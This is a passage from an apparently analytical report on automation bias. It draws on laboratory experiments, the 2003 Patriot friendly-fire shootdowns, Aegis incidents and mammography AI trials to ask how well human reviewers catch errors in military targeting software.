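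The researchers told half of the participants how reliable the "unknown" answer was, and those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. This suggests that people can use a fallible aid sensibly if they know how fallible it is. But soldiers may not get that information. Jamieson told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that people in the field do not want to disclose how reliable their systems are, "because that's sensitive information". The design is also limited in helping soldiers tell civilians from combatants, because civilians do not carry military transponders and a device of this kind would label them all "unknown".

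*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in all. Participants saw a rapid series of images, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot or an animated character then gave its own opinion, and participants could change their answers. The experimenters had warned them that the adviser could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

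When the adviser disagreed, participants reversed both the identification and the decision to kill in most cases. They had been right about 70% of the time before they heard the advice, which was effectively random, so deferring to it made them considerably less accurate. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and a more human-like adviser was only modestly more persuasive.

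This result does not show how often targeting analysts would catch wrong advice, because their task differs in two ways. Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked images again, so they had only a shaky memory to weigh against the advice and could reasonably suppose that a computer's memory was better. An analyst can replay her footage, which should help her catch errors. But the participants also made up their own minds before they heard any advice, which should have made it easier to resist, while an analyst who reviews a nomination usually sees the software's answer first.

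### People who ignore good advice

In other experiments, people have relied too little on the machine. In three experiments published in 2002, Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues showed nearly 275 students photographs of terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students had help from an automated detector or, in some conditions, from what they believed was another person. They tended to rely on themselves even when they would have done better to follow the aid. They said they expected more of the automated aid than of a human adviser, but they were more likely to ignore the automated one.

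Dzindolet proposed that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so judge their mistakes harshly. In further experiments, published in 2003, students initially trusted the detector. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

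Some of this may be a general reluctance to take advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and a supposedly human adviser. Participants made too little use of both. False alarms are another common cause. Parasuraman and Victor Riley point out in *Humans and Automation* that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Most of its warnings are then false, and people start to ignore them. An analyst would probably lose trust in nomination software in the same way if it kept nominating water trucks as targets.

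Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a recent field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But what people say about how they use advice is a poor guide to how they use it. In one simulator study, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, and then wrote on a questionnaire that such a warning would not be enough by itself.

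The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Dzindolet's students lost faith after seeing the machine make mistakes, and the Berlin students who had seen an early failure were much less likely to follow wrong advice later. People seem to defer to a machine until they see it make a mistake, and then to trust it less, sometimes less than they should. If so, an analyst's trust will depend heavily on which mistakes she sees. She will notice when the software labels a bus shelter as a launcher, but she may never learn that a house she approved last month was the wrong one, because nobody went back to check. She could then trust software too little if its mistakes are silly and too much if they are plausible.

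A 2025 review by Guglielmo Romeo and Daniela Conti examined 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, most of them about newer AI systems, in fields from medicine to public administration. It found that automation bias varies with people's expertise and knowledge of AI, how their trust develops over time, and how hard the output is to verify, in addition to the excessive trust or shortage of attention that older accounts blamed. Researchers who measured only accuracy may have missed shifts in criterion like the one Benk and Miller found in 2026.

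### What the laboratory leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments, the participants had good evidence that the machine was wrong. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always accurate, and in the Berlin experiments the readings clearly contradicted the false diagnosis. Such experiments measure how often people fail to use evidence they have. They don't cover errors that the machine shares with the reviewer's evidence, which even an attentive reviewer can't catch, so in this respect analysts in a war have a harder task than the participants did.

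It is harsher in other respects, because most participants were students who had known the task for only a few hours or days and lost nothing by getting it wrong. Analysts do the work for a living and know that people may die, and colleagues and a legal adviser may question their conclusions. Other experiments have tested whether experience and responsibility make people more careful.

The numbers are also hard to compare directly. Skitka's 65% is the share of false prompts that people obeyed, with six prompts per person spread over just more than an hour. The Berlin figure of 18 out of 42 is a share of people, each of whom received one wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. The second experiment suggests that some of those 18 might have caught another wrong diagnosis. A targeting cell reviews a continuous stream of nominations over weeks, and no experiment described here lasted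 long enough to measure how that affects a reviewer's attention.

The experimenters also did not reproduce the pressures on an analyst. A student who rejected the aid's advice had no commander waiting for targets and no backlog of other nominations. No participant in the three military simulations had to check a target file, for example to find out whether a building that everyone had listed as a barracks still was one. Participants instead had to pair a target with a gun, interpret a signal from a rifle or remember a picture.

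## What did the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about human supervision?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, faced many pressures that were absent from the experiments. They had to decide within moments whether the objects on their screens were Iraqi missiles. They shot down two allied aircraft by mistake, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot unit.

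Patriot software classifies the objects that the radar tracks, and soldiers in a control van monitor the classifications. In semi-automatic mode, the launchers fire only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, they fire unless an operator stops them. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot radars cover a lower and more crowded part of the sky, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

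### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 (already 23 March in Kuwait), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query, got no reply, and fired. The two men aboard, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

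*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, explains why the Patriot system mistook the Tornado for a missile. The software recognised missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification query. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

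The queries are part of "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder answers a signal from the ground. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used.

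The crew's check therefore added little to the software's own. The software had counted the broken transponder's failure to reply as a sign of a missile, and the crew then took the same failure as confirmation. Because both relied on that transponder, a more sceptical crew could have repeated the query without learning anything new.

The crew lacked useful information that other people had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

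The Board put the time available at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the sequence, but only the longer one might have given the crew time to ask the neighbouring battery. The Board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the missile had been real, though, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

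### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) says the missile destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only a radar. Nobody was hurt. The Patriot crew did not fire, so the incident reveals little about how they checked the software's classifications, but it shows that bad tracking could endanger the crew as well as the pilots.

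After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile launched. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

Just after midnight on 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce these "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

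Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion until shortly before the incident, used Army sources in *Blue On Blue* to reconstruct what the crew saw. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the crew's position. Battalion headquarters had the same track. If overlapping radars had created the ghost, their agreement was a product of the same fault, even though it looked like strong corroboration.

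The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director meant only that the batteries should prepare. The director either did not know that they were in automatic mode or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's jet instead, killing the 30-year-old pilot.

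The crew had seconds to act, though Riggs gives no exact figure. They could have called up the track's speed, which would have helped them tell an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. It is unclear whether anyone queried White's transponder.

About 100 miles to the south, a second battery's screen relabelled the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. The officers there had more time. Although they had orders to launch, they waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot. This is the best evidence from the war that a crew could catch the software's mistake, but it comes from unnamed sources, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

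Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's summary said soldiers at two batteries were to blame for misidentifying the jet and violating launch procedures, but did not explain the misidentification. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

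### Separating the causes

The software's classification was wrong in both shootdowns, but for different reasons. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped with a ghost track. The Army had warning of both problems. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that tests had shown the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion. The Army acknowledged in an internal report, quoted by Riggs, that this information never reached the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

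Missing data links mattered most in the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". White's case shows the limits of better links, because the battery was in touch with its headquarters, which had the same false track.

Because the system was in automatic mode on 2 April, an order to prepare resulted in a launch. Automatic mode probably did not cause the Tornado shootdown, since according to the British account the crew launched the missile themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Requiring human approval did not guarantee that the person made a separate judgment.

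Training made it harder for crews to use the time they had. The Tornado's Board of Inquiry considered the Patriot crew fully trained, but found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills". Hawley says that the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, in which it thought Patriot had performed very well.

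The same success encouraged trust. Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Did the crews simply trust the machine too much?

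Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He wanted to know how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The numbers support his worry. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, and Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,500, there would have been about as many false missiles as real ones. A crew that fired at every missile symbol would then have been wrong half the time. Riggs reports that there were actually hundreds of false tracks. Trusting the symbol without question was therefore a serious mistake, even if the software identified nearly every aircraft correctly.

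However, if there were hundreds of false tracks, the crews held fire on almost all of them. Many may never have met the conditions for firing, so they shouldn't all be counted as errors that a person caught. Hawley calculates that two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Calculating how often crews caught errors would also require a count of the false tracks they considered and rejected.

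Ding puts the blame much earlier, on how the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed the software. They followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers settle the requirements at the start and soldiers try the product only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Operators had to handle whatever the software could not, and nobody had established that they were able to. Ding argues that even crews with more experience could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the system.

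This argument is persuasive about the Tornado, where the crew had almost no evidence against the classification and testers had already found the weakness. It is less persuasive about the F/A-18, because Ding concedes that ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development, and the southern battery held its fire with the same kind of equipment. White's death also seems to have changed how the crew that shot him down behaved. According to Riggs's sources, their screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once the next day. They had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but they did nothing because they no longer trusted the system. The students in Berlin who had seen their aid fail became more careful in a similar way.

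Ding's wider theory also rests on four cases, three accidents and a successful airlift, so it cannot show how often software from a waterfall process works safely. Hawley's explanation fits the Patriot evidence better. He traces the operators' automation bias to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Those decisions affected how often the screen was wrong and what a crew could check it against, and the crew's trust in the screen affected whether they checked at all.

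### How the Navy runs a similar system

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input, but Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy runs it very differently from the Army's Patriot. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Commanders can also automate individual tasks, such as sending IFF queries, without automating the decision to fire.

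A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises having aircraft look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, though, it tells sailors to assume that the contact is an enemy. The Tornado, whose transponder was not replying, might have been no safer near an Aegis ship than near a Patriot battery.

People can also go wrong when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar, while they were also fighting Iranian boats. Official investigators emphasised stress and human error. Ding points out that an engineer had argued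 in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, but the display had none, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. The ship may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft landing on a carrier. In either case, the crew did not defer to the machine, and distrusting it more would not have saved the passengers.

A recent accident suggests that the Navy's approach does not prevent the kind of mistake the Patriot crews made. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets near their carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another. Both aviators in the destroyed jet survived. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Seck (2025), in *Five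 minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators considered the shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. These accidents do not establish which doctrine is safer, since Kahn and colleagues compare notable accidents without giving error rates for either system.

### Analysts with more time

A targeting analyst may have minutes or hours to decide, while a Patriot crew had seconds, and the analyst is seldom under attack. The crew that fired on the Tornado believed that waiting could kill them. An analyst who waits more often risks losing a target, and so has less excuse for approving one on weak evidence.

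But extra time helps only if it brings different evidence. The Tornado would soon have changed course, and the southern battery could look up the speed of its supposed missile. An outdated database entry will look the same no matter how long an analyst studies it.

The false corroboration in both shootdowns is a closer parallel, because an analyst who confirms a nomination using the records that produced it is like the crew that queried a dead transponder. Targeting cells can also repeat the Army's failure in Jordan if one cell learns that the software mislabels water trucks and does not tell the others. And just as the tactical director ordered more than he intended, an analyst might mark a detection as worth investigating and colleagues might treat it as a confirmed target.

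An analyst's mistakes are harder to discover than a Patriot crew's. An air force knows when a jet fails to return, and the RAF's investigators had the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the quickest change. After White's death, it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley judged this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and thought it effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the war did not test the new rule. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot firings in 2017.

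The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, a better shared picture of the airspace, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. The Army came to accept that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to question the software's classifications. It also developed a Fire Coordination Center for battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, so that the decision to fire would no longer depend on two people in a van.

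The improvements were only partly successful. When the Army tested new Patriot software and the new centre a few years after the war, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training exercises without reaching the required standard. Even so, those who requested the software's release to the field mostly ignored these problems.

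Hawley reported that by 2017 training was not substantially longer, and soldiers still left hands-on roles before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

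## What does breast-cancer screening reveal about humans checking machine flags?

Patriot crews fired so rarely, and kept so few records, that nobody can calculate how often they caught the software's mistakes. The figures for breast-cancer screening are much better. Radiologists read hundreds of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) every week, and for more than two decades many of them have had software that marks suspicious areas. Only about six in 1,000 screened women turn out to have cancer, so radiologists face the same difficulty with rare targets as baggage screeners.

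Researchers also eventually learn who was right. A clinic recalls a woman whose mammogram looks suspicious, and further tests, including a biopsy if necessary, establish whether she has cancer. If radiologists clear a woman who has cancer, doctors usually diagnose it later, and researchers can find the case in a cancer registry. A cancer diagnosed after a clear mammogram but before the next screening is an *interval cancer*. Researchers can count these to estimate sensitivity, which in medicine means the share of cancers that screening finds. They can also calculate specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

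In a comparison with targeting, a cancer corresponds to a real military target, and a recall to an approved nomination. A false alarm, or recalling a woman who does not have cancer, corresponds to approving a false nomination. Screening researchers tend to emphasise how many cancers radiologists find, because a missed cancer can kill, but false alarms matter more for civilians in a war.

### The older software

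American regulators approved computer-aided detection, or CAD, for mammograms in 1998. The software marked places on the image, and the radiologist decided whether each mark deserved attention. By 2008, radiologists were using the software for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Early laboratory studies had shown that the software could mark cancers on selected images.

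Computer-aided detection (CAD) did much less well in ordinary clinics. At seven American facilities that adopted it between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. The detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, and specificity was almost identical.

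More worryingly, among the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup and nobody had randomly assigned mammograms to the two conditions. But they offer a plausible explanation. Even on the most optimistic view, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find the one extra cancer that CAD would reveal per 1,000 women. CAD also left some cancers unmarked, and an earlier experiment they cite, by Taplin and colleagues, found that radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them.

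These are omission errors, and they can leave a reviewer worse off than having no software. *The message matters* reviews experiments in which people missed more cancers when a prompt failed to highlight the right place than when they had no prompt at all. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the drawbacks of CAD made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced their over-reliance on CAD. A targeting analyst could make the same kind of error if software draws a box around a truck but not around the children beside it.

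### Deliberately wrong ratings

Studies of clinics rarely show what an individual radiologist does when the machine is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by making up the machine's advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

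When the supposed AI was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the 11 inexperienced radiologists were correct only 19.8% of the time and the 11 moderately experienced ones 24.8%. The five most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were correct 45.5% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which is the mistake most like approving a false nomination. The lead author said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that he had not expected the AI to affect even the highly experienced radiologists.

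*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and did not test a working product, so these figures are not catch rates for a real clinic. The radiologists saw a rating with every mammogram, so the results don't show how they would have done on the same 12 images without one. Choosing the wrong category also does not always change what happens to the patient. Three in ten ratings were wrong, which may have made the radiologists suspicious of the system. If so, they would do even worse with one that seldom fails. But no patient's health depended on their answers, and they may take more care at work.

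### Two large studies of newer systems

Newer AI systems have done much better than CAD in real screening programmes. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but they looked at the image before the software displayed any marks on it. They were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false.

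The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in advance. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but displayed an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The radiologist could then revise that judgement or reject the alert.

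The MASAI figures below come from an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. The PRAIM rates are statistically adjusted for the radiologists' choices.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 15.4 | 15.3 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
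| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 | not compared | not compared |

In both studies, radiologists using AI found about one more cancer per 1,000 women without raising more false alarms, and in Sweden they did so with 44% fewer readings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final MASAI results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference chance could easily produce. The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so.

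The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Over the whole trial, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it (6.4 versus 5.0), but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years under ordinary screening. Some would have become dangerous, and others might never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, an expert panel interprets the extra detections favourably because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Even in breast-cancer screening, two years is not always long enough to establish whether a flag was correct.

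PRAIM's results warrant more caution. Some radiologists preferred to read "normal" mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, so the two groups of women were not comparable. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group, and their results held up in several checks. But the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on that correction. The research team also included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

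### How often radiologists rejected false alerts

PRAIM also reports figures that approximate a catch rate. Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 mammograms that they had just judged unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected the rest. About half of the accepted alerts led to a recall, and 204 of the 541 women recalled had cancer.

If every alert that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis is counted as false, there were 2,029 false alerts. Radiologists rejected 57% of these straight away, and colleagues reviewed the rest. Only 337, or 17%, led to the recall of a woman without cancer. The true share of false alerts caught may be somewhat lower, because some of the rejected alerts may have pointed to real cancers. Researchers will know more after two or three years of follow-up.

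First readers rejected only 57% of false alerts, even though they had already reached the correct answer by themselves each time. Accepting an alert just sent the case to a consensus conference, where both readers and a head radiologist discussed whether to recall the woman. Accepting a doubtful alert was reasonable when the next step was a discussion, but it would be much less reasonable if the next step were an operation. A military that measured its own analysts would have to count wrong approvals separately at each stage, because a low catch rate at the first stage may not matter if later stages catch the errors.

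The "normal" label may have made radiologists less vigilant. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among about 155,000 mammograms with that label, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, where nobody saw the label, they found 25 among about 107,000, or 2.3 per 10,000. These numbers are small and unadjusted, so the difference could have another cause, but it would be expected if radiologists relaxed when they saw the label. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms.

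This reliance probably did little harm overall, because the label was nearly always right. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, and only 20 of them were found to have cancer, so the human check of these mammograms mostly added false alarms. When the researchers recalculated the results as if no radiologist had looked at the "normal" mammograms, the cancer detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and there were 15% fewer recalls.

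### Why did the newer systems help?

The software used in PRAIM is itself better than CAD. In PRAIM, one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis that would otherwise have been missed, whereas CAD, on the optimistic estimate, produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer. Radiologists have good reason to look again when they know that an alert is often right, but not after they have dismissed a thousand false marks.

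In both studies, the software also changed how radiologists divided their attention. In earlier studies of the software that MASAI used, mammograms that scored 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening found. If the same was true in MASAI, the second readings went to a group of mammograms in which about one in 20 showed cancer, compared with about one in 160 overall. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram with the "normal" label, 30 seconds for one with no label, and 99 seconds for one that triggered an alert.

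When radiologists saw the AI's output probably mattered too. In PRAIM, they made their own assessment before they saw an alert, whereas those in the Dratsch experiment saw the AI's rating while they were deciding. This may explain some of the contrast between the studies, but nobody has isolated the effect of timing, and MASAI had good results even though it displayed risk scores from the start.

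The good results also don't show that radiologists have stopped deferring to wrong advice. A programme's totals can improve because the machine is usually right, just as Skitka's students did better overall with an aid even though it misled them when it failed. MASAI's published totals don't show how often its readers caught the AI's mistakes. The trial and the Dratsch experiment can therefore both be correct, but the experiment is more relevant to an analyst whose job is to catch false nominations.

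### From the clinic to the targeting cell

The finding that wrong advice misleads experts carries over best to target verification. The Dratsch radiologists judged a familiar kind of image with the machine's result beside it, and an analyst who checks a box around a truck does much the same. Her situation is less like that of the radiologists in PRAIM, because she usually sees the software's result before forming her own judgment. The findings on unmarked cancers should also carry over, since they suggest that reviewers neglect whatever the software leaves unmarked.

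The trials' encouraging totals apply much less well to targeting, because a screening programme examines a fixed number of women, while nomination software can lengthen the list of targets. The number of wrong approvals can then rise even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

Radiologists get better feedback than analysts do. When a recalled woman does not have cancer, clinics usually finish her tests within two weeks, and registries reveal many of the cancers that radiologists missed. Programmes can use this information to correct the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the software's thresholds. Reliable error rates can also help reviewers. In the experiments in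 *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the software's false-alarm rate into account when it flagged a cancer, but not when it cleared the image. Targeting cells seldom learn whether a nomination they rejected was correct, and often don't learn whether one they approved was. Analysts are therefore likely to judge their software's reliability less well than radiologists do, and their errors are likely to last longer.

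In a clinic, a second reading means that another radiologist looks at the original images. In Germany she does so independently. In the Swedish trial she could see her colleague's assessment and the results were still good, so complete independence is evidently not essential. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, withheld the AI's results from the radiologists while they read, so they could not defer to it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI could still send a mammogram to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had picked it. Even in screening, the gain from a second human reader is modest. One meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues put it at 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The gain is likely to be smaller in a targeting cell if the second person reads a file that the first has written.

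Time per case is harder to compare between screening and targeting. A radiologist can often clear a mammogram responsibly in 16 seconds because the four images in front of her, and perhaps those from the woman's last visit, contain most of what she needs, and she can recall the woman if she is unsure. A short review therefore doesn't prove carelessness. An analyst might judge a clear picture of a truck just as quickly, but she could not establish in 16 seconds, or from any picture, that a man belongs to an armed group. Screening times are a fair guide for identifying a truck but would be badly misleading for deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group.

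Unlike a tumour, an enemy tries to deceive observers. It covers launchers with tarpaulins, builds decoys, moves at night and changes these habits when it learns what the software detects. This makes the work harder for both the software and the analyst, and it will often produce shared errors, because a decoy that looks real in the footage can fool both. Hiding among civilians is more dangerous still, since it makes the things that analysts must tell apart look alike. An analyst may have the advantage of knowing about a new trick before anyone has retrained the software, but on balance an adversary should make catch rates lower than in screening.

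The *consequences of error* differ even more. In PRAIM's AI group, 82% of recalls were false alarms. The programme can tolerate this because a false alarm, though frightening, leads only to more tests. Of every 1,000 women, about 113 were referred to a consensus conference, 37 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 7 had cancer. These later steps provided much of the protection against false flags, and each step from the recall onwards produced evidence that the first reader had not had. A recall is therefore closer to a request for another drone flight than to the approval of a strike. An army that copied the radiologist's quick look but not the tests that follow would lose much of this protection.

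This difference should make analysts stricter than radiologists. If their superiors reward caution, analysts could catch a larger share of the machine's mistaken flags than readers did in any of the screening studies. They would also reject some real targets, whereas screening programmes accept many false alarms to avoid missing cancers.

Radiologists also have a fairly stable definition of what they are looking for. A pathologist can check a finding by examining the tissue, and a cancer will still be a cancer a few days later. Even so, people disagree to some extent about which cancers are worth finding. In PRAIM, the rate of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI, and the researchers do not yet know how much of that increase is useful. In war, a target's status can change while an analyst is checking it,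 as when families move into a former barracks. The analyst may then approve a strike on civilians even though the software's label matches the image.

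## Are soldiers and officials more or less prone to automation bias than the public?

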